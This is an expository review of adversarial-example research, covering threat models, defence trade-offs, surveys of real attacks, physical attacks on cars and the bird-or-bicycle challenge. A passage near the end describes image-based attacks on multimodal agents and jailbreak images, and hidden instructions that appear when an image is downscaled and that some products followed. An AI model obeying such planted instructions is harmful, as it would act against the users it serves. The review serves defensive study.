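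Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, noted that an attacker needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake by a classifier with error rate $r$, and can then submit the same input again and again. If the error rate is 2%, an attacker with 10,000 tries would need about 50 to find a mistake and would then cause errors on the remaining 9,950, for an overall error rate of about 99.5%.

Adversarial training increased this exposure in Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered pictures and the adversarially trained one 12.7%, so an attacker would need about 21 tries on average against the first and 8 against the second. The difference hardly matters if the attacker can keep trying, because both networks would soon fail, but an attacker who gets only one try is more than twice as likely to succeed against the adversarially trained network.

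People attack classifiers this way for fun. Gilmer and colleagues found Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. In Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer reviewed their paper and concluded that the first threat to plan for is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

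The attack works best when any mistake will do and the attacker can choose freely among inputs. Someone who needs one particular wrong label out of ten would need very roughly ten times as many tries. Speech recognition has so many possible outputs that trying inputs until one produces a chosen wrong sentence is nearly useless. Failed tries can also be risky. Goodfellow contrasted a guarded entrance with face recognition, where each failed attempt may lead to arrest, with a detector of fake images, where a propagandist can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones get through. The propagandist needs only one success, and can then spread that image with the detector's apparent approval. The intruder can't search this way unless they can buy the same software to test at home, or attacks developed on other models also work on it.

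### Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper presents his view in a separate subsection. He thought that volume was usually irrelevant to security, and that the important factors were whether errors are easy to find, whether the attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them, so that an attack developed on one model works on another.

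His example was the one-step attack, which turns each picture into one specific altered picture. Together, these altered pictures occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images, but anyone can compute them, and most undefended networks get them wrong with high probability. In Gilmer's earlier research on an artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose ordinary error rate was below one in a hundred million, which also suggests that rare errors can be easy to reach.

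A year later, Goodfellow argued that better ordinary accuracy could not stop the test set attack either. To keep the error rate over 10,000 tries at 5%, a classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand. He thought many tasks contain too many ambiguous inputs for any fixed classifier to achieve this, so he proposed models that change while in use. His simplest example remembers every input and declines to answer when one comes back, which stops an attacker from reusing a mistake. But a mail filter built this way would also decline to judge the second copy of a legitimate message sent to two people, and an attacker could get around it by altering each copy slightly. Goodfellow offered the example only to show that a changing model can resist an attack that no fixed model can.

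This position is awkward for both sides. It implies that lower test accuracy alone does not make a defence bad for security, but also that the usual robustness score, an average over randomly chosen pictures, does not account for attackers who choose the picture themselves. Goodfellow advised weighing the two kinds of accuracy according to the conditions in which people will use the model. He thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

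### How common attacks would have to be

A short calculation makes that trade-off explicit. Suppose a defence costs $c$ percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, and let $p$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. The defence changes overall accuracy by

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

A defence that loses 5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 45 on attacked ones therefore breaks even when 5/50, or 10%, of inputs are attacks. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a successful attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to $c/(c+kg)$, where $c$ is the loss and $g$ is the gain. With $k = 100$, the same defence breaks even when about one input in 900 is an attack.

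Gilmer and colleagues took a real example from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each label before turning them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the network during training if its logits for a picture differ from those for an attacked version of the same picture. On ImageNet, with an $l_\infty$ budget of 16/255, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. On the paper's figures, the defence was worth having if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. A gain of 27.2 points and a threshold of 7.1% imply a loss of about 2.1 points on ordinary pictures, which fits the "slight dip" to 72% that Kannan and colleagues described.

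The gain soon disappeared under a stronger attack. In the same month that Gilmer's paper came out, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan's group had released. Raising the number of attack steps in the group's own code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the network's accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the wrong label it was aiming for 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The defence had made the loss more uneven around each picture, so gradient methods took longer to find harmful changes, but it had not removed them.

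An undefended network also scored roughly zero under this attack. With $g$ close to zero, the break-even rate is close to 100%, so the defence gave the released network almost no benefit and did more harm than good at any realistic rate of attack. Kannan's group accepted the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, objected that Engstrom's group had tested only one model and had not trained it in the way Kannan's group mainly recommended. Mosbach's group trained networks on half ordinary and half attacked pictures, added logit pairing, and attacked the networks from many random starting points. The table shows the break-even formula applied to their results, with an undefended network as the comparison. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version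 of ImageNet.

| Dataset and $l_\infty$ budget | Cost on ordinary pictures (points) | Gain under attack (points) | Break-even rate of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.9 | 89.9 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 37% |

Most of the benefit came from adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to a network trained entirely on attacked pictures raised its accuracy by 0.2 points under attack and lowered it by 4.2 points on ordinary pictures, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 95% of inputs were attacks.

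Later defences did much better. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 93.68% of ordinary pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. Even compared with an undefended network that got every ordinary picture right and every attacked one wrong, it would break even if about 8% of pictures were attacked. However, $p$ counts only attacks that stay within the budget. If the attacker covers the object or picks another picture, $g$ may be zero or negative, and no rate of attack would then justify the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

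### Where subtlety might be necessary

Some systems process inputs that nobody looks at. An attacker has no reason to keep changes to those inputs small, so the lack of a person who could step in doesn't make small changes matter more. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about models that run at scale, and concludes that errors from visible changes matter just as much. A secure unattended system would have to resist small changes along with everything else, so robustness to them is necessary but far from sufficient.

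Software can take the place of the human observer, though. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) considered a doctor who wants an insurer's software to confirm a diagnosis that pays better. The doctor could send in a scan from a patient who really has the disease. But eye scans, X-rays and skin photographs can identify people almost as fingerprints do, so the insurer could compare each picture with the patient's earlier ones or search for the same patient under another name. Altering the patient's own scan would get past both checks.

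Subtlety may matter when an attack has to go unnoticed for months, as in the same example. A doctor who bills fraudulently makes the most money by being able to continue, and an expert may later review the images. Vulnerabilities can also last because hospital software changes slowly. In 2013, most American hospitals still used an edition of the standard disease codes published in 1978. Finlayson and colleagues also imagined a company altering scans in a drug trial, where approval could be worth billions of dollars. They showed that invisible changes could fool classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer.

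Their case meets much of Gilmer's challenge, since the attacker has a strong motive, can't freely choose the picture, and must avoid suspicion for a long time. But it still doesn't quite require an indistinguishable change. A reviewer who sees only the altered scan can't compare it with the original, so the scan only has to look genuine and appear to belong to the right patient. If the hospital has kept the original, a program can detect even an invisible change by comparing the two files' pixel values. The scenario was also a prediction in 2018, because it depended on insurers and regulators starting to rely on such software.

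Online advertising is a closer match. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance on the screen. They replied directly to Gilmer and colleagues, calling ad blocking a case where the small-change threat model is "entirely appropriate". Advertising networks lose money when a blocker works. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so a network can download it and study its classifier in full. The network has to show the advertisement its client has paid for, and can't keep designing new ones until one gets past the blocker. It also doesn't want users to notice anything wrong. The researchers fooled all seven of the visual detectors they tested, and built a single pattern that worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement.

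This is a strong counterexample to the claim that nobody needs to start from a given input and change it discreetly. It is less clear whether the changes must be *indistinguishable*. Users don't have the original advertisement to compare with, so everyone involved might accept a faint texture that looked like part of the design. Gilmer and colleagues had written that if a realistic case for norm-bounded robustness emerged, researchers should study that case in practical detail, but that it would not justify a broad study of hypothetical ones.

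Ad blocking also shows why present attacks may not predict future ones. When Tramèr's group wrote, Facebook was getting past one popular blocker by scrambling the page code behind the word "Sponsored", which is easier than attacking a neural network. That trick does not work against a blocker that looks only at the finished page, so the classifier becomes the obvious target. The stop sign argument has the same weakness, since it assumes that crude attacks will remain available, and better engineering could make them harder.

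Gilmer and colleagues agreed that research should prepare for future threats, but wanted it to favour realistic situations. Part of their case against the norm would hold even if attackers became more sophisticated. Someone skilled enough to compute a small perturbation could also produce a large one, a patch or a rotation, and would have no reason to stay within the defender's $l_p$ limit. They noted that the best defences in the norm-bounded setting had been trained on that same measure and did not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack. More capable attackers would therefore make robustness in general more valuable, but would not make the $l_p$ limit a better description of what they can do.

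## What is known about attacks on deployed systems

Gilmer and colleagues based their argument on what a sensible attacker would do and had little evidence of what attackers had done. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for that evidence in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (2022). Some of the six worked at companies including Meta and the security firm Norton, and could describe systems that outsiders rarely see. According to the slides of a 2023 talk by Apruzzese and colleagues, the idea came from a research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

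### Phishing pages and incident reports

The group first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. It held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then studied a security company's product for detecting phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into entering their passwords. Several image classifiers examine each page, for example to recognise the logo, and the product sends uncertain cases to a human analyst. In July 2022, these cases included 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they rejected were simply unlike the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

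The tricks on the 100 pages were simple, and some pages had several. The phishers altered the company's name in its logo in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 left out the logo. Phishers have used distortions like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the tactics took little effort, were often effective and were unlikely to have come from gradient calculations.

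This is good evidence that crude tactics are common, but weaker evidence that subtle ones are rare. The researchers conceded that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made. They also studied only pages the product was uncertain about, which excluded any it confidently took for genuine. Attacks that maximize the loss tend to cause such confident errors. Finally, the researchers sorted the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible.

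Later records are larger but no more conclusive. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in the database as of March 2026 but does not report how many involved adversarial examples. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, matched 320 incidents from before 2025 to particular AI companies and found that most concerned content safety, such as harmful output, whereas academic papers and the companies' own policies dealt mainly with technical flaws. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, compiled 32 security incidents from earlier reports and new ones they had collected, and found that many came from neglecting ordinary security and privacy practices.

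The public record includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. More than a third of the 264 AI companies in Piao and colleagues' sample had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Subtle attacks are also harder to notice than crude ones, so the record probably undercounts the attacks in dispute, though nobody knows by how much.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal incidents that companies never publish. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a team at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial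 examples in the physical world. One security analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

These answers measure concern, which depends on people's knowledge of attacks and the technology they own. Only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and the team suggested that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise.

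For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About one in six said yes, but many of their descriptions were of data breaches or hijacked computing power, or were too vague to classify. Three described evasion, meaning an altered input that misleads a trained model. One said job seekers had spammed a recruitment system. The other two described image recognition errors that sent autonomous vehicles on dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another participant had watched users do something close to the test set attack, trying out different comments to learn what set off a spam filter and then sharing the results with others.

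Practitioners who thought evasion was irrelevant to their work mostly said that outsiders could not access the inputs, that the attack made no sense for their application, or that nobody would gain from it. Six of those who rated evasion highly relevant saw it as a problem of ordinary model errors rather than security.

A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners to describe access to one of their AI systems rather than give opinions about threats. An outsider could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1% of cases. In 34.6%, an outsider could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model. Research on norm-bounded perturbations usually assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which fits about one in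 25 of the systems surveyed.

An attacker who doesn't have the model can learn about it by sending queries. The survey compared the number of queries outsiders could make with the number required for the 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review. About a fifth of the participants did not answer.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing that many |
|---|---|---|
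| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues saw a mismatch between attacks and deployed systems, because few systems set their query limit at the number most attacks needed. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, and roughly a quarter of the participants allowed at least 1,000. The researchers therefore treated evasion as a practical possibility that needs defences. Their figures describe the access an attacker could have, not whether anyone has used it, and they depend on practitioners knowing every way into their own systems.

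There is little newer evidence of this kind. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small for these results to be more than suggestive.

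### What an attack costs

Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, explained in 2022 why adversarial examples were a low priority there. He wrote that computing one was easier than building a tool that could produce many different attacks without a shared feature that would give them away. Since plenty of existing attacks already got past detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" His argument does not depend on gradients being hard to compute, so better attack software would not by itself change his conclusion.

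Another case study from Apruzzese and colleagues shows how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same as before but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries, 320, but finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team used 9,982, probably with a program that needed little human effort. Research papers usually count queries, and by that measure the slowest of these attacks took the least effort. The winners spent some of their time waiting to see how others did, so the dates overstate how much they worked.

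The competition required the altered page to look unchanged, a constraint as strict as any in the norm-bounded literature. Contestants met it by rearranging code that visitors never see, so their changes would have measured about zero under a pixel norm.

To see what researchers had been studying instead, the group reviewed papers from the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 1,549 papers, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

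| Property | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Studied only deep learning | 89% |
| Ran experiments on images | 63% |
| Studied evasion | 52% |
| Released their code | 51% |
| Never mentioned economics | 27% |
| Tested a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Studied malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |

Only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none of the cost measurements included human effort. The review did not count the papers that used an $l_p$ limit. It also left out the machine-learning conferences, where much of the norm-bounded work appeared, so it describes the work of researchers who presumably care most about real attackers.

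### Signs, patches and production cars

Researchers have tested the stop sign scenario on the road, using changes that people can see. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their own classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen in 84.8% of the frames. The stickers were bold because a faint pattern easily disappears as the camera's distance, angle and light change. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a colourful patch, obvious to anyone nearby, that hid the person holding it from a program that detects people.

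Trials on production cars used even simpler means. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed a few small stickers on a road and got a Tesla's driver assistance to steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. Teslas from 2016 read the limit as 85, and one with adaptive cruise control began to speed up. The McAfee team had started with computed patterns but found it didn't need them. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a study in which real cars stopped for the projected image of a person. The developers had told the system to give priority to anything shaped like a human, so it did what they intended, but Apruzzese and colleagues still count the attack as a success.

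Published attacks on traffic sign recognition do not work reliably on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested several and found that some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but success across all the systems tested was much lower than earlier papers suggest. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent recognition throughout the car's approach.

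All of these were demonstrations by researchers. In the surveys, the closest thing to a report of a real attack is a pair of autonomous vehicle errors, which the respondents themselves doubted were deliberate. Patterns meant to confuse cameras have reached the public as clothing. The Italian company Cap_able sells brightly patterned knitwear intended to stop software from detecting the wearer as a person.

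### Advertisements, artworks and screenshots

The strongest examples of a realistic threat from small perturbations involve an attacker who must show people a particular image but wants software to misclassify it. Online advertising, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in reply to Gilmer, fits this description. In his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged attack research by whether it offered new ideas, attacked a real system and used a realistic threat model, and ad blocking was the example he marked as meeting all three. He wrote of malware in the same slides that "Lp perturbations don't matter".

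The ad-blocking study also found that one Facebook user's post can mislead a blocker that scans the whole page into hiding another user's post. Because a blocker can change what its owner sees, an attacker who controls its errors can too. The study demonstrated these attacks in experiments and did not find advertisers using them.

Many artists, by contrast, have used small perturbations to protect their work from image generators, which can learn to imitate an artist's style from a few examples. Tools such as Glaze, released by a group at the University of Chicago in 2023, add a faint pattern to a picture before the artist puts it online, so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. People have downloaded these tools millions of times. This use comes close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, because the artist has to start from a given picture and wants it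 to look almost unchanged to human viewers. However, the artist is the one seeking protection, and the "defender" is the imitator's model. Glaze also limits its changes with a perceptual distance, not a pixel norm.

The protection is weak. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The researchers processed protected pictures with simple, freely available techniques such as enlarging the image, trained a generator on the results, and asked people to compare its output with that of a generator trained on unprotected art. None of the tools prevented convincing imitation. Imitators can also wait for better methods of removing the pattern, while artists can't strengthen it on pictures that other people have already copied. The cloaks therefore show a real demand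 for small perturbations without showing that they work.

Assistants that read images are a more conventional target. Some of them, called agents, act on what they see, for example by clicking through a shopping site for a user. An attacker who controls one picture on the page might redirect them. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah et al., 2025) tested this in a test environment, not on live websites, by making imperceptible changes to a single image that filled less than 5% of a web page. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the agent pursued the attacker's goal 67% of the time.

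Such attacks are much harder without access to the model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 openly available models that take both images and text. They computed images that made a model comply with harmful requests. These images worked well on the models they were computed for but rarely on others, even when a single image was computed against several models at once. Adversarial examples for early image classifiers had transferred more readily. Developers of most leading assistants keep the weights secret, so poor transfer is a real obstacle to attackers. It is less of an obstacle when a product first passes images through an openly available component, and Wu's attacks were most successful against agents of that kind.

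An attacker may not need to fool the model. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits reported images that looked harmless at full size but revealed written instructions when a service shrank them for its model. Several Google products followed the instructions. Apruzzese and colleagues had already cited an earlier version of this attack against image classifiers and pointed out that the model's answer is correct for the picture it receives. The attack depends on concealment, because the user sees a different picture, but a model perfectly robust within an $l_p$ budget would still read the text.

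Concealment matters more when the user sees the same screen as the agent, because visible instructions might expose the attacker. If the agent works alone, ordinary text on the page may be as effective as a computed pattern.

### Defending the system around the classifier

Apruzzese and colleagues use Facebook's defences against spam to argue that robustness of a single model is the wrong thing to measure. A research paper might picture a spammer who alters an image until a classifier lets it through. On Facebook, that classifier is the last of four layers:

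- **Automation.** Software looks for signs that a program, not a person, is using the site. This blocks attacks that rely on sending many queries in a short time.
- **Access.** To post anything, the spammer needs an account, and other checks look for fake or stolen ones.
- **Activity.** Spammers behave differently from ordinary users, for instance in how fast they post and whom they contact.
- **Application.** Only here do classifiers examine the content itself for nudity, hate speech and the like.

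The layers also exchange information. An account that looks slightly suspicious, but not enough to block, may get a lower limit on how often it can post. After a detection, the system may remove the post, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time. This makes it much harder to improve an attack by trial and error, as the test set attack does.

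On this basis the group recommended that threat models cover every component of a system and state the resources, including human effort, that both attacker and defender need. They also asked companies to share outlines of their systems with academics, and researchers to publish their code without fear of blame for mistakes. They considered it proper for research papers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but thought the assumption a poor guide to where a company should spend its money.

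But many of the surrounding safeguards are themselves learned models. Each of Facebook's layers may combine deep networks, simpler learned models and hand-written rules, and the phishing detector was a collection of image classifiers. How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose that four layers each miss 10% of malicious posts. If their mistakes are independent, one malicious post in 10,000 gets through ($0.1^4$). If all four miss the same posts, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. An attacker who finds an input that fools several models at once raises the share that gets through from the first figure towards the second.

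Facebook's layers have some protection against this because they use different information. Changing an image doesn't make a new account look old or a fast poster look slow. The sign memory in commercial cars helps for a similar reason, since it is a rule about time and doesn't depend on reading the same altered picture again. Safeguards that use the same input as the main model are more doubtful. Some of the agents that Wu and colleagues attacked used a second model to judge their progress and choose better actions. This improved the agents' ordinary performance, but the attacks succeeded more often when they targeted the second model as well.

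## Adversarial examples without a norm limit

A model's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how it handles a strip of tape on a speed limit sign, a cropped logo or a colourful patch held in front of the body, because these all fall outside the norm-bounded setting. In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their criticism, a group at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest in which the attacker could submit any picture. Goodfellow contributed to both the criticism and the proposal.

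*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimated how few pictures the standard problem covers. Of all possible grey pictures of 229 by 229 pixels, its formula puts less than one in $10^{47{,}000}$ within 16 brightness levels of any of 40,152 ImageNet test pictures, although the paper prints the much larger share of one in $10^{4494}$. Nearly all the pictures outside this range are meaningless noise, and Goodfellow had already argued that volume alone matters little for security, but almost every new photograph of a familiar object is outside it too.

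### Three definitions

Brown and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any input, from any source, whose correct label is unambiguous to people and which the model confidently gets wrong. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested that attackers could photograph birds, render them in 3D software, edit pictures together or use a generative model. Small perturbations also count, as do ordinary photographs that the model misclassifies, so the definition includes the test set attack.

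Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had used the term a few months earlier for something narrower, namely pictures that a generative model makes from scratch. Their generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $y_s$ into a picture of that class. The attack starts from a random list $z^0$ and adjusts it until the target model $f$ gets the picture wrong. *AT-GAN* (2019) gives the quantity to minimise as

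$$\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log C\big(y_s \mid G(z, y_s)\big) \;-\; \max_{y \ne y_s} \log f\big(y \mid G(z, y_s)\big).$$

The first term penalises any of the $m$ random numbers that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value. The second rewards pictures that a separate classifier $C$ still assigns to the intended class, and the third rewards pictures that the target model confidently assigns to a wrong class. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms. The attack therefore still limits changes to the generator's input, but the pixels can change a great deal.

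The classifier $C$ stands in for a person, but it may accept a picture that no person would recognise, so Song and colleagues also had people check the results. On handwritten digits, house numbers and celebrity faces, people confirmed that the pictures belonged to the intended classes. The attack succeeded against both adversarially trained classifiers and classifiers with proofs of robustness. The proofs remained valid because they cover only the neighbourhood of a given labelled picture, and the attack was not limited to such neighbourhoods.

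Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, brought back a condition about what people notice. They start from a picture the model classifies correctly and allow any change not defined by a pixel norm. Most people must still give the altered picture the same label, the model must misclassify it, and the picture must pass as unmodified. For the last condition, people rate pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the average ratings of altered and unaltered pictures may differ only by a small tolerance. The raters don't compare an altered picture with its original, so the condition is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues called "non-suspicious" than to "indistinguishable".

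| | Brown and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the picture comes from | Anywhere | A generative model, from scratch | A change to a picture that the model got right |
| Whether it may look altered | Yes, if the label is clear | It must look like a genuine member of its class | No, judged on average |
| Whether a small norm-bounded change counts | Yes | No | No |
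| Whether an untouched photograph counts | Yes | No | No |

Fazlija and colleagues attribute the condition that changes go unnoticed to Brown's group, among others, but Brown's paper contains no such condition. If a model misclassified a photograph of a bird under an obvious purple filter, the attack would succeed by Brown's definition but not by Fazlija's.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown's group chose the easiest task they could find that still needed machine learning. A model had to tell birds from bicycles, which ordinary networks can do almost perfectly on ordinary photographs. The proposed rules were as follows:

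1. **Clean pictures.** Several people look at each candidate photograph. It enters the dataset only if all of them agree that it obviously shows a bird or obviously shows a bicycle. The object must fill at least half of the picture, with nothing cropped or hidden.
2. **Defenders.** A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To rule out models that always abstain, the model must answer at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures and get all of those right.
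3. **Access.** The organisers publish the model's code and weights, so attackers can study it and test pictures at home.
4. **Attacks.** Each team may submit up to ten pictures a day. At least three people label each one. If all of them see a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence has lost. A single error is enough, but the model may abstain on as many of the attackers' pictures as it likes.
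5. **Prizes.** A review board puts a small prize on the most promising defences. The first of these to go 90 days without a confident error wins half of the prize pool.

The option to abstain makes the defender's task easier, because the model does not have to guess about strange pictures. But the standard is far stricter than robust accuracy, because an attacker with a copy of the model can use the test set attack to search for very rare errors. A defence that lasted 90 days might be good, or the prize, whose size the organisers had not yet set, might have attracted few skilled attackers.

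Before opening the contest, the organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks. SPSA changes pixels within an $l_\infty$ limit and estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on slightly different inputs. The boundary attack follows the border between the model's two classes to look for a misclassified picture close to the original in $l_2$ distance. The third rotates and shifts the picture.

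Brown and colleagues showed that defeating the first two attacks, the boundary attack and SPSA, would prove little. They built a model that adds random noise to each picture and reports only 0 or 1 for each class. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and the 0-or-1 outputs leave SPSA with no slope to measure. Both attacks failed completely, although the model was no better at recognising birds. The trick doesn't work against rotations and shifts, because the organisers searched for those by brute force.

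The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the best results. All scores are accuracies at 80% coverage.

| Model | Clean pictures | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Google Brain baseline trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
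| Google Brain baseline trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

The ImageNet baseline almost always failed against the pixel attacks but did fairly well against rotations and shifts, so a high score in that column is less impressive than it looks. In a simpler version of the contest, which used two kinds of handwritten digit, a baseline trained by Mądry's method scored 0% under rotations and shifts. It also scored only 19.6% against SPSA, which suggests that it was a weak example of the method.

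According to a note on the page, Qin and colleagues have claimed to solve the warm-up, and the organisers are checking the claim and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the page in a software index, dates the note to April 2020 and the last change to the project's files to September 2020. The note was still there when the index last updated its copy, in July 2024. The project's pages contain no record of a launch, a broken defence or a prize, so the full contest probably never took place. It was meant to settle whether any classifier can avoid confident mistakes on an easy task when attackers may submit anything, and that question remained open.

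### Norm-bounded defences against other changes

Smaller experiments have tested whether a model trained to resist small perturbations also resists other changes. Rotations and shifts were among the first changes tested. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues let the attacker choose just three numbers, an angle and two distances. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a typical range of up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels in either direction. The attacker can follow the gradient, try every combination on a grid, or sample some combinations at random and keep the one the model handles worst.

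The attacker has only three numbers to choose, one rotation and two shifts, and can try nearly every combination. Whole degrees and whole pixels give $61 \times 7 \times 7 = 2{,}989$ combinations, which a computer can check quickly. This search doesn't need gradients, so a defence can't survive by making them misleading, as some defences against norm-bounded attacks had done, and the measured accuracy is close to the true worst case. According to *Adversarial Examples*, accuracy fell by between 34% and 90%, depending on the model and dataset, even though the models had been trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures.

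Newer networks still have a version of this problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how state-of-the-art models represented about 40% of test pictures. The paper also proposed a repair that selects which part of the picture is given to the model. With the repair, a one-pixel shift could fool the models on under 5% of pictures, and accuracy fell by about 1%. The proof given for the repair covers only shifts.

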